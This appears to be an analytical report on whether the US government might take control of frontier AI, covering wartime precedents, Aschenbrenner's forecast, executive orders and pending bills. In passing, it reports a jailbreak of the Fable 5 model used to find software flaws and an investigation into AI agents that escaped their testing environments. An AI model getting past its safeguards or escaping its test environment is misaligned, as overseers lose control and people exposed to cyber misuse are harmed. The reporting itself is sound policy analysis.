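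The program combined work on chips and computer designs with three military applications. The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the Navy would get software to help it manage battles, and Air Force pilots would get an AI assistant called the "pilot's associate". DARPA set the goals and paid companies and university groups to do the work, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

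Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a disagreement between DARPA's leaders about how specific the program's goals should be. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought research was too uncertain for anyone to name the final applications in advance. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, was willing to name them, and he won Washington's support for the program. A military AI project today would probably face the same pressure to name applications, because research budgets are easier to defend with a list of products.

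The vehicle and the pilot's associate did not succeed as integrated AI systems. Most accounts of why draw on one history, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), so they are only partly independent of one another. One review of the book, *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that many of the program's goals were premature. If so, better management would not have saved them. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, contrasts the program's huge spending on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because the web ran on an internet that DARPA had helped to create.

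The failure is only weak evidence that the military could not lead AI now. Most commercial AI ventures of the 1980s also disappointed, and the program cost less than a tenth as much as the Manhattan Project after inflation. DARPA did better in the 2000s, when its competitions led to the first self-driving cars and one of its research projects led to Apple's Siri. But companies turned that research into products, and could then fund further work from sales, without DARPA.

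### How well the precedents fit frontier AI

The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison for frontier AI because the bomb had no private market. Stine compares the bomb and the moon landings with federal energy research. The bomb and moon projects each had a single clear goal and the government as their customer, while new energy technology had to sell commercially. Frontier AI is more like energy research. Companies already earn large revenues from a mass market, and AI research has no single test that would show the work is finished, as a test explosion did for the bomb.

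Private money also removes one of the main reasons for the state to lead. No company would have built a plutonium plant for its own purposes in 1942, and Groves had to persuade DuPont to build one for the Army. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year, and the same share of GDP today would be roughly $120 billion. Amazon and Alphabet each planned more capital spending than that for 2026 without the government having to persuade them, though not all of it is for AI.

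Integrated circuits are a better match for AI, though in the 1970s rather than the early 1960s. The Pentagon could influence the first chipmakers because it was nearly their only customer, which is not its position with AI companies. It can adapt commercial models, as it eventually had to with chips, or pay heavily for custom models that may fall behind.

Unlike a chip supplier, an AI company can cut off a model that it hosts, which gives the military more reason to want control. Texas Instruments, for example, could not switch off a missile's guidance computer after selling it.

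The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the strongest precedent for a takeover, since it put the core of a technology under government ownership after everyone had seen what it could do. But the government had built that industry and already owned most of it. The act provided compensation for private owners of fissionable material, but there can't have been many. Under a similar law for frontier AI, the government would have to compensate investors in some of the largest companies in the country.

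Time would also be short. The Army took 31 months to get from Roosevelt's final approval to a working bomb. An AI project that began in December 2026 and took as long would finish in July 2029, six months after President Trump's term ends. An AI project may well go faster, especially if the government starts with a company's existing model and staff. But one that began from scratch could easily outlast the administration that ordered it, and the next president might not want the project.

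## Arguments that the state will take over, and arguments that it will not

People who argue about a state takeover still often start from a 2024 prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which would probably fall within the current administration's term. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can.

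Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, although he also thinks the country will need such a project whoever is president. The two claims are easy to confuse, but whether a takeover is a good idea does not determine whether it will happen.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

His argument has four main premises:

1. AI much smarter than people, which he calls superintelligence, will arrive within years and decide the military balance. He thinks it will probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s.
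2. Officials will come to believe this, perhaps after an AI system hacks critical infrastructure or after they discover Chinese spies in the leading companies.
3. Start-ups cannot protect superintelligence from foreign spies or manage its dangers, and a chief executive should not command that much military power.
4. Once officials believe all this, they will take charge, however late.

In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading companies will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

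The prediction that AI would alarm officials looks more plausible now than it did in 2024. When Anthropic announced Mythos in 2026, it gave the model only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, because it worried that the model could be misused in cyberattacks. According to the essay in The Cairo Review, a company that does this has already conceded the main premise behind state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

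Officials responded in 2026, but with much less than a national project. They restricted two Anthropic models for eighteen days and set up voluntary testing. The leading companies have not merged, and Congress has not approved even the $46 billion that the Pentagon wanted for AI infrastructure. Aschenbrenner didn't expect the mood in Washington to change until 2026 or 2027, so he could still be right, but much more would have to happen within two years.

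Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late because it has done so before. After the first warnings about atomic bombs, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money from the government that later paid for the whole Manhattan Project. In early 2020, Congress went from near indifference about Covid to spending more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. Both are good examples of sudden action, but because he chose cases in which the government eventually acted, they don't show how often officials see a serious threat coming and never do much about it.

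The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is his claim that security alone would make a government project necessary. He is probably right that no company can hold off a determined foreign intelligence service without the government's help, but security seems to require only close cooperation. The government could vet a company's staff, monitor its networks and guard its data centers while the company went on deciding what to train.

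His point about military power is harder to answer with guards and background checks. He notes that private companies help make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them hold a finished one. A company that trains a superintelligent model holds the finished product from the start. If officials saw a model as that kind of weapon, they might not be satisfied with good security at a private data center.

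People could also disagree about whether the prediction had come true, because Aschenbrenner does not insist on literal nationalization. He suggests a joint venture, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Either arrangement could pass or fail the forecasting workshop's test for a government-led project, depending on its terms.

The government would find it harder to control frontier AI companies than Lockheed. Lockheed earns 92.5 percent of its revenue from government contracts, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, so it has little choice but to build what the government wants. Frontier AI companies could turn down a Pentagon contract and survive, unless the government had some other leverage over them.

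### Manhattan Projects in name

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the USCC, a congressional commission that studies the security risks of trade with China, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). It said AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

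The implied argument is that China is racing for AGI, that whoever gets it first will gain a great advantage, and that the United States will fall behind without a national program. But the steps the commission proposed were modest for a program named after the Manhattan Project. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels for government orders.

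None of this involves taking over a company. The government would acquire the AGI, which meets half of the workshop's definition, but the recommendation does not specify who would decide when training starts and stops. The government could therefore be either the leader of the project or a very large customer.

The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, criticized the commission for calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". That is a serious problem for the commission's argument, because if China was not racing for AGI in 2024, an American program might have given it a reason to start.

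The commission's priorities seem to have changed. In 2025 its leading recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports that the commission's main AI proposals in November 2026 were regulatory: security checks on Chinese models used for sensitive purposes in the United States, and limits on chip exports that might reduce American supply. The commission only advises Congress, and Congress has not created the program it asked for in 2024.

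The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memos to the President*, from early 2025, comes closer to proposing military leadership. It recommends several AGI programs at once, including a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington. A general would lead that project, and the president's AI adviser would oversee it. The think tank compares this arrangement to Operation Warp Speed, the federal program for Covid vaccines, and expects military engineers and quick permits to speed up construction.

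The memo is vague about ownership and lists "the nationalization issue" among the matters the government should clarify. It also assumes that the country can afford several such programs because AGI is "not a pure hardware game". This assumption now looks weak, since AI research takes enormous amounts of hardware and Congress did not fund even one large Pentagon computing program in 2026.

The Trump administration's November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission called the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay by a political science student, points out that the mission is a scientific platform built around government laboratories, with no mechanism for the industrial work that AGI would require.

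### Will a state accept a supplier's veto?

Another argument for takeover, which does not depend on superintelligence, is that no state will let a private supplier decide what its military may do. On this view, if the military comes to rely on a company's model and the company can refuse lawful uses, the state will take control of the model or the company.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 made the question of a state takeover much less hypothetical. *If AI is like nuclear weapons* (TBPN Digest, 2026) recounts how the technology analyst Ben Thompson compared AI to nuclear weapons and argued that companies cannot expect to control how governments use something so powerful. His remedy is much milder than the comparison suggests, as he wants Anthropic to sell to the government and Congress to pass new laws.

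Thompson's readers disagreed about what he was defending. Nilay Patel, a technology journalist, called the column a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber (2026) read it as a case for letting elected leaders, not the heads of defense contractors, set defense policy. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that if the public objects to mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, it should restrict by law what the military may do instead of trusting a vendor to refuse.

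All of these arguments are mostly about who should decide. They are less convincing as predictions, because the Pentagon has already accepted a supplier's limits. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to a contract that ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to a speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion. The same administration later found such limits intolerable. So a state can accept a supplier's veto for a while, and how long seems to depend on who is in charge and how badly the military needs the model.

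The likelihood of a state takeover also depends on whether another company will sell to the military. On the night the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Silver wondered in *13 thoughts on Anthropic, OpenAI and the Department of War* whether the military would be stuck with Grok, which he considered well behind the leading models. By morning he had learned that it would not be. When the military can switch suppliers that quickly, one company's refusal gives it little reason to take over that company.

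The argument that the state will take over gets stronger if one company pulls far ahead or if all the best companies refuse the same thing. June offered a hint of this. Only months after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, the company's best model, with Anthropic's engineers working inside the agency. At least one part of the government thought the model was worth having despite the quarrel, but it got the model through cooperation, without owning anything.

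### Soft nationalization and escalation in stages

People who predict soft nationalization agree with Aschenbrenner that AI will matter more and more to national security and that the government will want more control over it. But they argue that officials want particular things, such as secure models, early access and a way to keep dangerous capabilities from rivals, and can get these through rules, contracts, vetting, export controls or a seat on a board. They expect officials to combine such measures as problems come up and to nationalize a company only as a last resort.

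The main objection is that this argument treats AI as a fairly normal technology. A president who thought superintelligence was a year away might not care much about shareholders' lawsuits. Defenders can reply that officials who now rely on ordinary regulation are unlikely to become that alarmed overnight, and will try lesser measures first. If those work, the case for a takeover gets weaker.

The essay in The Cairo Review presents this as three successive stages. The author expects Washington to consider a formal takeover only after a crisis or if none of the three stages satisfies it.

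| Stage | What it could include | Where things stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Required reports and incident notices, model tests, disclosure of large computing clusters | Companies gave federal officials early access voluntarily |
| Conditional permission | Official access to training runs, approved lists of users, a government say over risky releases | The Commerce Department restricted two models for eighteen days |
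| Operational integration | Classified development, secure facilities, government direction of computing capacity | Eight companies had agreed to serve the Pentagon's classified systems, but companies still directed their own computing |

The stages have not come in order. Federal testing was still voluntary when the government put companies' models on classified systems and briefly controlled who could use two of the models. The government has also dropped one control, President Biden's reporting requirement for developers. These look like separate kinds of control that an administration can tighten or loosen one at a time, rather than successive stages.

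The essay also names four events that could push Washington toward the third stage or beyond it:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, for example in hacking or biology;
- a major training run or jump in ability that officials learn about too late;
- military dependence on frontier models for work such as targeting or cyber operations;
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

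Mythos was an early case of a model crossing a threshold, as the author says. The episode that followed in June also partly fit the second trigger, since Amazon reportedly had to tell officials about the way around Fable 5's safeguards. The military and the intelligence agencies now also use frontier models more. But together these developments led only to a temporary export restriction and a voluntary testing program.

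That fits the author's view that soft nationalization advances through improvised responses to crises. It also shows how hard the model is to use for forecasting. The author doesn't say how large a triggering event must be, so if one occurs and no takeover follows, anyone can say it was too small. The author is clearer about the outcome, and expects companies to remain private but work under security clearances and mandatory reporting, and give the government priority in a crisis. That would be a big change from today, but the companies would still decide what to train most of the time.

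### Would a takeover lose the race?

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known case against nationalization in "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", which The Free Press published on March 15, 2026. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argues that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state has far more power. He adds that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. He concludes that nationalization would wreck the companies that produce the American lead and give that lead to competitors.

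Cowen sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, as he disclosed in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, a later column that criticized the June restriction. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and China is a useful test of it. Beijing could force its AI companies to do almost anything, but it mostly steers them, and the Cairo Review essay suggests that it fears losing researchers and slowing their work. Still, Washington might be more tempted than Beijing to seize a company, because US companies can refuse its demands, while Chinese companies already do what they are told.

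If Cowen is right about the damage, a takeover would be a mistake, but it could still happen, because governments sometimes damage industries they are trying to use. To conclude that it will not happen, we would also have to assume that officials agree with him and care more about the lead than about control.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, describes how the damage might happen. The author spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier company, and thinks that much of what makes such a company good is in the heads and habits of a few people, where nobody can seize it. In an invented scenario, the government first forces Anthropic to hand over an existing model without restrictions. The victory loses value quickly, because competitors have something better within a quarter.

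In one scenario, the government demands a retrained model. Anthropic delivers it, but takes twice as long as usual because its staff have stopped working late and started documenting everything. Three or four senior researchers quit. Investors notice the political risk, which makes it harder for the company to raise money for computers. The government has to rescue the company in exchange for board seats, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

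Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence is less likely than any one step. The essay's best evidence is Meta, which offered researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had not caught up with the leaders when jhallard wrote in early 2026. If one of the richest companies in the world could not quickly reach the frontier by spending more, a government agency with civil-service pay would probably struggle too. The essay also put the American lead over Chinese companies at about seven months, so a takeover that disrupted the best company for a year could erase that lead.

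The talent argument may not last, though, as jhallard admits, because every leading company is trying to automate its own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can collapse under pressure, but one run by 15 executives and many AI systems looks more like an ordinary defense contractor, which the government knows how to handle. The government might therefore get control simply by waiting. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, although choosing what to research is harder to automate.

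Aschenbrenner predicts that AI progress will frighten officials into acting, but the same progress would also make it less damaging for researchers to leave. If the government had taken over in 2026, it would have lost much of what it was trying to take when researchers left, but by 2028 it might not.

Compensating the companies' owners gets harder with time. jhallard puts the value of these companies at about 25 times their yearly revenue. At that multiple of its annualized third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would be worth about $1.7 trillion, more than the Pentagon's entire budget request for fiscal 2027. The government could try to take only the model and the computers, but it would still face claims over intellectual property and contracts. Congress could change the law and find the money if it became frightened, but it has been calm so far and would not act while it remains calm.

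People also say that government is too slow to lead a technology that changes every few months. This is true of building AI, since the commission's recommendation is two years old and has produced no program. But government can stop AI more quickly, as it did when one Commerce Department order took two models off the market. An administration that wanted a veto over frontier AI could probably have one long before it had its own project.

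The remaining argument against a takeover is that the state can buy what it needs. The Hamiltonian Journal essay notes that President Roosevelt did not nationalize Detroit's factories in 1940. The government financed plants and guaranteed orders, and companies ran production. In 1987 the Pentagon and 14 chipmakers set up SEMATECH, a research consortium, and each side paid half of its $200 million annual budget. The companies set its research agenda. The essay credits SEMATECH with restoring American leadership in chips, but this overstates its role, as many other things were changing in the industry at the time.

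Its proposed AGI consortium would work similarly, with company representatives holding most of the board seats. The consortium could not build AGI products of its own, so by design it would not meet the test for a government-led project. It would be more useful to a government that wants the industry to succeed and is content to buy the results than to one that wants a particular model built or wants to prevent a dangerous one.

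### Should the state take over?

Aschenbrenner's case for a government project rests partly on safety. He argues that competing companies can't easily stop to fix a problem because a rival will pass them, whereas a single project with a clear lead could delay a training run for three months. He would also bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, much as the United States and Britain pooled their atomic research during the Second World War. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

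A merger would end the race between American companies, but it could intensify the one between countries. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues that a US project to gain a decisive advantage would provoke rivals, as the Manhattan Project provoked the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this when he imagines officials who want to pause for safety and then learn that China has stolen the model. The central project would then face the same pressure the companies did, with no second American project to fall back on if it made a mistake. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the premise and argue that the supposed race with China is not worth running.

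In a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and gives Vietnam as an example of what the United States can do when unconstrained. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders to prevent this, since they already restrain a military that could seize power. But those checks depend on many people being able to refuse, and a military that ran on obedient AI would need fewer people.

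Some people who favor nationalization do not want the military involved. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of corporate profits. They propose nationalization only if investors give up on the companies first, which would also make the companies far cheaper to buy. Investors had not given up on them by late 2026.

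## What the White House and Congress have ordered, proposed and left alone

Congress has passed so little on frontier AI that almost everything the federal government has done about it since 2023 rests on executive orders and agency letters, which gives each administration a lot of freedom. President Biden required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs but let them decide what to release. President Trump dropped that requirement, and then in June 2026 his Commerce Department decided for eighteen days who could use two of Anthropic's models. Neither president took the power to start or stop a company's training run, so neither created a government-led frontier AI project.

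| Lever | Biden | Trump's second term |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies had to report large training runs, security measures and safety tests | No equivalent federal duty; some states have laws of their own |
| Testing before release | Voluntary, though companies had to report the results of their own tests | Voluntary; the government can see a model up to 30 days early |
| Public research | A pilot that shared computers with academics; tools for testing models | The Genesis Mission, with over $5 billion for AI in science |
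| Ownership | No stakes in AI developers | A stake in Intel, and talk of stakes in AI developers |
| Release | A rule on exporting models, which Trump rescinded | An order that took two models off the market |

### Biden's reporting duty and its repeal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, and its text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were building, or meant to build, powerful models with possible military or criminal uses. They had to report:

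- current and planned training, and how they protected it from spies and saboteurs;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

Until the department wrote its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The cutoff was 10²⁰ operations per second, enough in theory to reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

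Because the duty covered planned training, officials could have learned about a large run before it began. They could not have stopped it, and the order did not entitle them to a copy of the model. Companies still funded and conducted the research and chose what to release. The order therefore meets neither part of the forecasting workshop's test, though it gave the government information it would need before it could control anything.

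Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other presidential actions (Federal Register, 2025). In a second order three days later, he gave as his reason that some existing AI policies were barriers to American innovation (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. They needed that review because revoking an order does not automatically undo the rules and programs that agencies have built on it.

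The repeal returned control of information to the companies. To fill the gap, California and New York have since passed laws regulating frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The administration has opposed state regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order on a single national policy, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If the federal government defeats state laws without passing its own, companies will have more control.

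### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a government AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Energy Department runs it under general direction from the president's science adviser. According to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official website, 15 federal agencies participate.

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that propose and test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and until late August 2026 to try to show the platform working on at least one of them.

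The order provided no money, and the work depends on what Congress appropriates. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. If all the money went to those projects, each would get about $18 million on average, which is a large scientific grant but very little for a frontier model. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $5 billion in under four weeks.

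Genesis moved funding and research toward the state, and parts of it could pass the workshop's test in a narrow sense. When a national laboratory trains a model of fusion plasma on its own supercomputer, the government decides when training starts and stops, and it keeps the result. But such a model is too specialized to count as frontier AI. It is less clear whether work with companies would pass, because the order leaves the ownership and licensing of inventions to later policies.

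The department could try to train a general-purpose model on the same platform. Nothing in the order plainly forbids it, and the platform's purposes include "large-scale model training". The obstacles are money, chips and staff. Such a project would be civilian, even though the order allows national security sites to contribute.

### Early access for the NSA

The administration almost had no testing program. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited leading AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May 2026, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order, number 14409, on June 2.

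The White House presented it mainly as a cybersecurity measure, and in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) the defense of government networks comes first. For frontier companies, the important part is section 3. The full text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

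1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get it early.

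The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the order gives a military agency a formal role in deciding which commercial models need special handling. The agency's decision has limited consequences, because developers can refuse to take part and the order doesn't allow this section to be used to require a license or permit for developing or releasing models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but thinks it builds "significant institutional architecture". That seems right, because once the NSA has tests, staff and a list of covered models, a later president or Congress could make participation compulsory without starting over. Companies may also find it hard to refuse the NSA because its parent department buys their products.

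Trump's order lets officials examine a model before its release, whereas Biden's officials received reports about models. But the order's classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, while Biden's interim reporting rules also covered help with biological weapons, attempts to influence people or events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might therefore never qualify for the program under Trump's order.

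The order fails both parts of the test. It gives the government a little more control over early use of models but doesn't change who controls training. The government also doesn't acquire the models it evaluates, because the order promises developers limits on use and disclosure.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Trump signed an order that ruled out using the order itself to license AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a license requirement on one company, Anthropic. The department's letter, which arrived on June 12, barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

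The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a single company to get a license to export something, without public notice or comment. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time they had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The method was mostly to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

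David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon. He said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated it, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If he is right, the government tried persuasion before issuing the order. But the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were its only concern. Hegseth, whose department had already broken with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. His reaction made it hard to dismiss the suspicion that the order was a punishment, though it doesn't prove it.

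The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. It also had to treat using a model as an export, although someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. The department has classified ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

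The government will probably respond by pointing to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. If a Chinese company can copy much of Fable's ability by asking it enough questions, access to Fable resembles a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay disputes this because the same rules do not treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer could work out the program's source code with enough effort.

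Export law fits a model's weights much better than it fits customers' use of the model, as Rozenshtein notes. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a restriction on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers. The government may therefore have a stronger legal claim to decide which scientists can work on a model than which customers can use it. Such a restriction could badly slow a company's research without giving officials any say in what the company trains.

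The department lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly let major American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 as "trusted partners" (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 the department lifted the remaining restrictions after a review of its security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A company had sued over the order only a week earlier, so a court had little time to decide whether it was lawful.

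For those eighteen days, the government had more control over use than under any other act of either administration. Anthropic still paid for and conducted the research. The government did not direct the company's training or acquire a model, so this act also fails the test.

### Shares, a new name and a task force

In June 2026, Trump expressed interest in public ownership stakes in the AI industry, and a reported OpenAI idea would set the stake at 5 percent. Neither appears to have led to a deal.

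The government's stake in Intel would be hard to copy at a frontier AI developer. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of Intel, without a board seat, largely in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved. Frontier AI developers have no comparable grants to convert into shares. If Anthropic were worth $1.7 trillion, a 5 percent stake would cost $85 billion, almost twice the Pentagon's entire request for sovereign AI infrastructure. The government would therefore need either a large appropriation or a gift of shares.

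An ordinary 5 percent stake would give the government a small share of the profits and votes, but it would not let officials start a training run or take a copy of the model. A special share with veto rights could give the government more control, and it does not always have to pay for one. In 2025 it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. A similar share in an AI company could in principle cover training decisions, but the government would have to offer the company something it wanted.

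Trump's order of September 29, 2026, which renamed AI "super intelligence", changed much less. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump had polled his social media followers on two names, and this one won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Apart from that, it gives the government no new role. If Congress adopted the new definition, laws that rely on the current one might cover different systems.

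On the same day, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the president. The accord is separate from the executive order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It is one page long and has no penalties or deadlines. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the meeting but did not sign.

Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4. ABC News quotes him in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) as saying it will coordinate the federal government's effort to keep the country's lead. Only one of its four leaders, Emil Michael, comes from the Pentagon, where he is technology chief. The others are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade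 Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force had no statutory authority and no budget. Its leaders have more power in their regular jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. The Force might help these officials coordinate their separate powers, but it cannot pay for a model or order anyone to train one.

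### Congress has proposed more than it has passed

Congress could give the government lasting control over frontier AI, but none of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward the one most relevant to the military in October. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes their bill as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power before Congress agrees on rules for the whole industry.

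The bill would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet other conditions. They would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their models' weights, and any cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

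The bill would restore part of Biden's reporting duty and add incident-reporting deadlines of a kind his order did not set. But it would apply through Pentagon contracts, so a developer could avoid it by not selling to the department. Anthropic, which the department left out of its May agreements, might be exempt despite having some of the most capable models. The bill would give the military more information, but not control over training or a model of its own.

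A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sounds more drastic because it mentions potential nationalization, but the mention does not authorize it. The draft suggests that nationalization has become respectable enough to mention in Congress, but it is weaker evidence that anyone there has a plan for it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would do the most to shift control of training decisions to the federal government. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill aims to prevent certain models from being built, so it would not meet the test for a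 government-led project, but it would leave companies less freedom than many versions of such a project would.

Other proposals address gaps that the June restriction exposed. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. That would fix the weakest part of the Commerce Department's case. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so. Anthropic objected to the June order but agrees in principle, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law.

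Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft from early June would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. This could matter more to companies than the bills with dramatic names, because it might replace several sets of state rules with one federal set. Its effect on overall government control would depend on how strict the federal rules were.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes a large military AI project less likely, mainly because the Pentagon's funding plan depended on Republicans passing it without Democratic votes. Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Reporting rules for contractors have a better chance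 than a ban because they have support from both parties and could go into an annual defense bill that Congress wants to pass anyway.

### What a new president could undo in January 2029

Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump's successor could revoke most of Trump's AI policy just as quickly, but its practical effects would take longer to reverse.

| What the next president may inherit | How to end it | What could remain |
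|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | A new executive order | The NSA's tests, trained staff and knowledge of past models |
| The Genesis Mission | A new order and no further awards | Completed models, shared data and signed agreements |
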